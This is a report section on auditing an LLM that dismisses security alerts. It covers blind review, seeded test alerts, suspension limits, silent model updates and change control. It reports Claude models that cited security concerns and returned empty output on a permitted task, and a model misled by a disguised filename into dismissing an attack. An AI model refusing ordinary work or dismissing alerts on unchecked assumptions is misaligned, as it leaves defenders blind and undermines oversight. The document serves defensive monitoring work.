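Reviewing dismissed alerts is tedious because nearly all of them are harmless, and the rarity of real threats itself seems to make people miss a larger share of them. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in laboratory searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

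Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the same effect in airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013).

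Most experiments use targets that are far more common than attacks are among dismissed alerts. An exception is a study of about 200 million searches in a mobile game about baggage screening, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the time if it appeared in fewer than 0.15%. They were playing for fun, so trained staff would probably do better.

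*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people were much less willing to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias may have inflated the average. In Microsoft's trial, seeing a "harmless" verdict had a similar effect on analysts, so a reviewer who sees the verdict and expects no attacks may be even more reluctant to raise an alarm.

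Airports already use a form of seeding. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted it. The performance data are secret, and other differences between the airports may explain the result.

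Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 81 participants, adding extra test targets raised detection of the real ones from 69% to 74%. Detection rose from 71% to 79% for the letter used in 80% of the test targets, and from 67% to 70% for the other letter, though the smaller increase could have been chance. Seeding may therefore mainly help reviewers catch attacks that resemble the seeded ones.

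Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. However, Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport staff who had such a burst continued to find more threats after it ended.

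These findings probably apply only partly to SOCs. A baggage screener spends a few seconds looking for a shape, while an analyst spends several minutes reading records and running searches. People searching for targets look at fewer objects when the targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. An analyst might similarly run fewer log searches, but this is a guess.

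The tendency to stop expecting attacks seems more likely to transfer. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people doing simulated office work handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The participants had not been asked to review alerts, so a SOC should measure its own reviewers.

### A review procedure

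An audit queue that contains only dismissed alerts isn't blind, because every reviewer knows that the model called everything in it harmless. The SOC should therefore mix in alerts that the model escalated, along with seeded ones. This hides the verdict and also makes attacks less rare in the queue. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. **Draw the sample.** Software selects dismissals at random from each group and records their chance of selection. It then adds escalated and seeded alerts and shuffles the queue.
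2. **Judge each alert blind.** An analyst examines the original records, runs any further searches, and writes down a verdict and a reason.
3. **Reveal the model's verdict.** The analyst can then change their mind, but the software keeps both answers.
4. **Settle disagreements.** If the analyst's blind verdict differs from the model's, a second analyst judges the alert without seeing either verdict. If the two analysts disagree, tier 2 investigates.
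5. **Reopen similar dismissals.** After a confirmed miss, the SOC responds to the attack and then searches for past dismissals with the same cause.
6. **Suspend dismissal if necessary.** When misses for an alert type reach a limit set in advance, the fixed policy sends all alerts of that type to analysts.

In the third step, it seems safer to reveal the model's verdicts in batches, at the end of a session, than after every alert. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right increased the shift towards "absent", probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Revealing the model's verdict after every alert could have the same effect, although the evidence that batched feedback avoids the problem comes from a single publication. Seeded alerts are an exception, because Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on test targets,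 especially missed ones, to remind people that targets do occur.

In the fifth step, the SOC should look for other alerts dismissed through the same mistake, as well as for the attacker. For example, if the model dismissed a certutil alert because the command line mentioned a nightly backup that doesn't exist, the SOC should reopen every dismissal that relied on an unverified backup, whichever machine or detection rule was involved. It can do this only if it has stored the model's reasons and the records they were based on. The SOC should leave these alerts out of its estimate of the miss rate, because analysts chose them for their resemblance to a known miss.

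### Staff time

According to Fuchs, large companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day. Suppose a model dismisses 90% of 3,000 daily alerts, or 18,900 a week. Suppose also that the SOC reviews 300 of those dismissals and 60 seeded alerts each week, at ten minutes each, and that analysts disagree with the model on 35% of the dismissals they review. Microsoft's control group raised false alarms at that rate on emails the agent had correctly called harmless.

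| Task | Alerts a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review of dismissals | 300 | 50 |
| Blind review of seeded alerts | 60 | 10 |
| Second review of disagreements | 105 | 17.5 |
| Total | 465 | 77.5 |

This is full-time work for about two people. The escalated alerts in the queue add little work, because analysts must review them anyway. Having people approve every dismissal in advance would take 3,150 hours a week, or 79 people. For reported emails, which took Microsoft's control group about 2.3 minutes each, the audit would take about 18 hours. These totals exclude tier 2 investigations and the time to create seeded alerts, which could be considerable at first.

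A year of reviews would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the SOC drew all 300 dismissals at random each week and never found a miss, the upper limit on the share of attacks among dismissals would be about one in 5,200. That rate would allow 189 missed attack alerts among the year's 983,000 dismissals, and it is higher than the limit of one in 8,000 from the earlier cost example.

If attacks were that rare, the cost rule alone wouldn't justify spending $20 on most of these random reviews. They are worth paying for because the SOC doesn't know in advance how rare attacks are, and because finding one systematic mistake can prevent many later misses. A small SOC that can't spare two people could cut the random sample first and keep the seeded alerts and disputed dismissals, which give more information per hour.

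### When to suspend dismissal

The SOC should set its limits before the audit starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep the queue short. For seeded alerts, it can calculate how often a limit would suspend a good model or let a bad one continue. The table gives the chance of suspension after 60 seeded alerts of one type.

| True miss rate | Suspend after one dismissal | Suspend after two |
|---|---|---|
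| 1% | 45% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 99% |

A limit of one would suspend a model with a 1% miss rate almost half the time, but this may be acceptable for stolen administrator passwords. A limit of two is more practical for adware, where a miss does less harm and the extra alerts would take up analysts' time.

The limit for real misses should be stricter. If attacks caused one in 8,000 dismissals of some alert type, 300 random reviews would include an attack only about 4% of the time. One confirmed miss is therefore good evidence that the true share is higher, and it is reasonable for the SOC to suspend dismissal of that type while it investigates. If the type has 500 dismissals a week and each review costs $20, suspension would cost about $10,000 a week, compared with $200,000 for one missed attack in the earlier example.

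A SOC that repeats the audit every week will eventually find a miss, even if the share of misses never rises above one in 8,000. At that rate, a SOC that reviews 300 alerts of that type a week has an 86% chance of finding at least one miss in a year. The decision to resume should therefore consider all recent reviews and the cause of the miss. A lost case, where the model dismissed every alert from an attack, should lead to suspension however the SOC discovered it.

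Before resuming, the SOC should fix the cause and test the model on new seeded alerts, because a fix that works on the old alerts may not work on others.

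## What changes after months of operation

A triage system that passed all its tests in January may be missing many more attacks by December, because attackers try new methods, the business installs new software and vendors replace models. The system's earlier dismissals also start to influence later ones, so one mistake can cause many others.

### How a dismissal feeds later decisions

A dismissal can become a label for training or scoring the model, an example the model reads in later investigations, or a reason to narrow the detection rule. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, uses past cases as examples in its own SOC. For each new alert, software fetches the cases analysts completed on the same rule in the last 30 days. One agent then looks for patterns in those cases and is told to treat the analysts' verdicts as the truth.

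After Elastic added this history, along with staff data and written guides for each rule, the model's verdicts matched the analysts' in 92% of cases, up from 60%. Elastic calls this agreement correctness, but its analysts can read the model's summary first and accept the verdict with one click, which also fills in the case notes. If they accept a wrong dismissal, later investigations rely on it as if it were correct. Elastic does not report a miss rate.

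Other vendors also use triage results this way. CrowdStrike has experts review its agents' decisions and adds their corrections to the training data. Panther argues that results should feed back into detection rules, because faster triage doesn't reduce the number of alerts. *Agentic AI Security* (Ballmer, 2026) describes a LimaCharlie product that suppresses noisy alerts automatically. Microsoft is more cautious. Its alert triage agent learns only from feedback that someone has explicitly given and approved, and only for email and collaboration alerts.

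Storing unchecked results can make a model less accurate. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to copy their earlier answers to similar tasks, including wrong ones. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of examples, 13.0% when it stored all its own answers, and 38.9% when it stored only those that matched the known correct answer.

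For an agent that classified network attacks, the corresponding figures were 60.3%, 60.0% and 63.3%. With 1,200 test cases, chance could explain those differences. The model was GPT-4o-mini, so a SOC would need to measure the effect on its own system. The SOC can't check most dismissals against a known answer, and blind review is the closest substitute.

Deleting a bad example may not undo the damage. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that store records of past tasks, rules inferred from those records, or both. A wrong rule affects what the agent does, and the record of those actions can lead it to infer the same rule again after someone deletes the original. The evidence for this cycle is only correlational, and the tasks had nothing to do with security, but in seven of nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored both records and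 rules did worse than those that stored only records. This gives a SOC some reason to store the evidence from past alerts instead of general lessons about them.

### How one missed attack silences later alerts

Suppose an attacker puts a program called backupsync.exe in a user's temporary folder and uses it to run certutil on stolen files every night.

1. On the first night, the certutil rule raises an alert. The model sees the program's name, assumes that it is a backup job and dismisses the alert.
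2. On later nights, the model finds the earlier dismissals among the past cases and dismisses each new alert for the same reason. After 20 nights, the history shows 20 harmless alerts out of 20.
3. Software that looks for noisy rules proposes an exclusion, so that the rule no longer fires when backupsync.exe starts certutil. An analyst sees 20 matching dismissals and approves it.
4. The alerts stop. The model has nothing to investigate, and the audit has no dismissals to sample. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, for example, does not classify alerts that a suppression rule has hidden.
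5. Six months later, another attacker uses the same file name on a database server, and the certutil rule stays silent.

The 20 dismissals all depended on one unchecked assumption, so they were weaker evidence than they looked. A 2% audit would probably have missed all of them and could not have found the later attack. Alerts seeded directly into the queue wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they bypass the detection rule. To reveal it, the SOC would have to run the attack itself, using the excluded file name.

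The SOC can keep one wrong dismissal from leading to others by recording who made each verdict and on what evidence. Dismissals that only the model has checked shouldn't count as labels or as grounds for an exclusion, however many there are. When reviewers find a miss, the SOC should also remove the examples and exclusions that came from it.

### Nine years of exclusions

Exclusions tend to last. The August 2026 study by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked them in SigmaHQ, the public repository of Sigma rules that many security products use. It covered 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules over about nine years.

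For each change, software counted the conditions that make the rule fire and the exceptions that stop it. If only the number of exceptions increased, the software classified the change as a new exclusion. One person checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 detected exclusions that they could judge. From the same sample, the researchers estimated that the software finds about 91% of all new exclusions.

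Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them (1,642 times against 304). Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which also accounts for exclusions still in force, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that 89.9% of exclusions last at least a year and 86.7% at least three years. A SOC that added ten exclusions a month and removed them as rarely would have about 320 of the 360 still in force after three years.

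Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions when the loss of coverage mattered more. When the rule was the only one in the repository for an attack technique, 63 of 71 exclusions were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 for other rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people usually review a rule because it fires, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would have prompted a review. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing of removals, about three-quarters of which came within a year.

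Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on file paths by choosing the right file name, as with backupsync.exe. One rule detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware does before it encrypts files. For three and a half years, the rule has excluded everything in the Program Files folder, with a comment that users should replace this placeholder with the specific programs they run.

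The study covers SigmaHQ's maintainers, who respond to reports from many organisations and so may behave differently from a single SOC's staff. Its data also can't show which exclusions were wrong, because that depends on each network. The study reused data from Long and Evans's *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), which calls for research that links rule changes to analysts' verdicts in real SOCs.

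Automation would probably make exclusions accumulate faster. People wrote these exclusions one at a time, usually for good reasons, and still rarely removed them. Software that turns dismissals into exclusions makes them easier to add but gives nobody a reason to remove them. A triage model should therefore only propose exclusions, and a detection engineer should check the original records before approving each one.

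Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend that each exclusion have a review date, and that maintainers see a warning when the rule is the only one for a technique. They would start with exclusions that are both broad and open to any attacker, which make up 12.3% of those based on file paths. A SOC could also run a copy of the rule that has no exclusions and raises no alerts, then include some of the hidden matches in the audit. Those matches would then prompt review again, though the study did not test this.

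### Why the dismissal rate stays flat

Many teams will watch the share of alerts that the model dismisses, but it says almost nothing about missed attacks. If p is the share of alerts that come from attacks, m the miss rate and s the share of harmless alerts that the model dismisses, then

dismissal rate = p·m + (1 − p)·s.

A rise in the miss rate raises the dismissal rate by only p times as much. The careful system in the earlier example dismissed 9,200 of 10,000 alerts, including four of the 20 from attacks. If it began to miss 16 of the 20, it would dismiss 9,212 alerts. Its miss rate would rise from 20% to 80%, but its dismissal rate would rise only from 92.0% to 92.1%. Chance alone typically moves the dismissal rate by about 0.3 points in a batch of that size. If attacks made up 0.01% of alerts, as at NCSA, the same failure would add 0.006 points.

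The dismissal rate can fall while the model gets worse, for instance if new business software sets off harmless alerts that the model escalates. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that tools that track only errors and response times cannot detect a gradual change in a model's answers. The miss rate on seeded alerts and the results of blind review are better signals of decline.

### Four other changes to prepare for

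| Change | Signal to watch | Test to rerun | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks or business activity | Programs, rules or log fields with no reviewed history | Seeded alerts for the new technique, and recent alerts that analysts have reviewed | Analysts decide these alerts until enough reviewed cases exist |
| New model or prompt | A vendor notice, or different answers to a fixed set of questions | The whole set of past attacks and seeded alerts | Return to the old version or suspend dismissal |
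| Different verdicts on identical input | Share of repeated alerts with split verdicts | Ten runs per alert on a stored copy of the logs | Send any split verdict to an analyst |
| Outage or overload | Age of the oldest waiting alert, failed searches and late logs | A rehearsal with one log source missing and twice the usual volume | Hold low-severity alerts undecided and send the rest to analysts |

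New attacks and new business activity both make past cases less useful. Canale's pipeline detected fewer than a fifth of the held-out attack types, mostly because the others never raised an alert. Business changes can also make a previously true explanation false. If the company stops using its old backup product, an alert that mentions it should be more suspicious, but the stored cases still support dismissing it. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters on later data than the data used to build them, and reporting how performance declines over time.

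A vendor can change a hosted model without telling its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent a tiny request every hour for more than four months to 189 hosted models from ten providers, and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the next word. For nine of the providers, the test detected 37 likely changes, or a little under one per hosted model per year. Nearly all were at companies that host open-weight models. The test detected two changes on Azure's four models and none on OpenAI's 19.

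This test costs about $0.14 a year per model. It works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and it can't show whether the model's verdicts got worse. Compliance documents may not help, because the model they name may not be the one customers are using, as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes.

An announced update also needs a full test. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no signal reliably predicts which items a new version will get wrong, so rerunning only the cases that seem risky isn't enough. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), three Claude models cited security concerns and returned empty structured output on one task, though an older version had filled it in. The triage system should escalate any alert that gets an empty verdict, as it would after any other failure.

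A model can give different verdicts on identical input. None of the models in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave the same result in all three runs of the same task, though Gemini came close. Canale's models, run at the lowest randomness setting, never changed a verdict. A SOC should therefore measure how often its model normally gives different verdicts on the same alert and investigate if that rate rises, because the model or its settings may have changed.

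*The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) proposes training a model on its own answers to make it more consistent. This could be dangerous when the model dismisses alerts. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses a certain kind of attack alert in 70% of runs. If an attack raises three such alerts and the errors are independent, the model has a 66% chance of escalating at least one. If training made the model always give its most common answer, that chance would fall to zero.

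**Outages and overload.** Recovery can take much longer than the outage. A system with 20% spare capacity needs five hours to clear the backlog from a one-hour outage. Shortening investigations to catch up is risky because models often treat missing evidence as a sign that an alert is harmless. Late logs cause the same problem, because a search can run correctly and find nothing if the records haven't arrived. Before accepting a dismissal, software should check that each log source has delivered records from after the alert. When the systems recover, the SOC should rerun triage on every alert dismissed during the affected period.

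### Whether analysts keep their skills

Junior analysts have traditionally learned the job by working through routine alerts. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. Of these, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 10% expected fewer opportunities for junior analysts to gain experience (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*). Another 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills (TechCentral.ie, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*). Job satisfaction had improved for 91% of those who said AI limited their skills and 92% of those who said it helped, so a manager can't detect a loss of skills by asking whether people are happy.

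The survey recorded opinions and did not test skills, and its respondents may be overconfident. Although 92% believed they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, 46% of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict in Microsoft's trial accepted a wrong dismissal. The two studies had different participants and questions, but the gap suggests that confidence is a poor measure of skill.

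Testing the same analysts repeatedly without showing them the model's verdicts would provide better evidence. A SOC that adds seeded alerts to its review queue already collects this data. It can compare reviewers' detection rates over time, and compare analysts who learned the job before the model was deployed with those who learned it afterwards.

Analysts could lose much of their practice. In the earlier staffing example, they would have handled 21,000 alerts a week without a model. With one, they see 2,100 escalated alerts, 300 sampled dismissals and 60 seeded alerts, which is 88% fewer in total. Most of the alerts they no longer see are harmless, but analysts learn from such alerts what normal activity looks like, and they need that knowledge to recognise a wrong dismissal.

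If reviewers' skills decline, the audit becomes less reliable even though its results look the same. In the earlier example of 300 reviews without a miss, the upper limit would rise from 1.25% to 2% if reviewers recognised only 50% of attacks instead of 80%. A SOC that still assumed 80% would still report 1.25%.

Hiring experienced analysts solves this only while other employers keep training them. SANS reports that organisations are hiring experienced staff instead of developing junior ones, and that only 24% offer clearly defined career paths. However, 30% of the leaders in Strike48's second survey were adding entry-level analysts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The survey also found that 42% were retraining tier-1 analysts to supervise agents, which is more worrying for audits because the job requires the judgement those analysts used to gain from routine triage.

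Blind review can provide some of the lost practice. A junior analyst could give the first verdict on each sampled alert, and an experienced analyst could then check every disagreement with the model and a random share of the agreements. The SOC could also turn off automatic dismissal for one alert type each week and have junior analysts triage those alerts.

### Change control

The SOC should test anything that can alter a verdict before it takes effect, including a new model, prompt, search tool, log format, set of stored examples or exclusion. Each test should replay the same fixed set of past attacks and seeded alerts, with the logs from the time. ALERT-BENCH, from Tsegai and colleagues, is a useful pattern for such a set. The replay should begin with the raw logs, so that it also tests whether the detection rules still fire.

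Comparing overall miss rates isn't enough. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which two consecutive versions reach different outcomes:

D = P(outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version).

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each miss ten of 200 attack alerts, and only two of the misses are the same. Both have a miss rate of 5%, but the new version misses eight alerts that the old one caught and catches eight that the old one missed. D, the share of verdicts that changed, is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. An analyst should examine all 16 changed verdicts, and if the eight new misses are all stolen-password alerts, the SOC should reject the update. D doesn't count verdicts that stayed the same for worse reasons, so the analyst should also check the cited evidence in a sample of unchanged verdicts.

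*RADE* also recommends testing each version on fresh cases that differ from the usual ones. Otherwise, adjusting the prompt until it passes the fixed set may improve results only on that set. The SOC can hide some of the attacks from the people who adjust the prompt. It should also change the model and the prompt separately where possible, because *AI Assurance* describes changing both at once as the riskiest kind of update. The SOC can rerun the fixed set every week to catch unannounced changes. At AIDA's cost of $0.11 per alert, running 200 alerts would cost $22.

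A new version that passes can then run beside the old one on live alerts, without permission to dismiss any. If the two versions give different verdicts on 1% of 3,000 alerts a day, analysts would have 30 disagreements to review daily, or about five hours of work.

The record of each dismissal should include the past cases the model read and the exclusions in force, as well as the model version, prompt and evidence. If the vendor doesn't disclose the version, the SOC can store the date and the latest results on the fixed set. These details determine how many dismissals analysts must recheck after a faulty update. In the staffing example, a bad version would dismiss 18,900 alerts in one week, and rechecking them all would take 3,150 hours. If analysts can see from the records that only 200 of those dismissals relied on the same faulty example, they can recheck those in about 33 hours.
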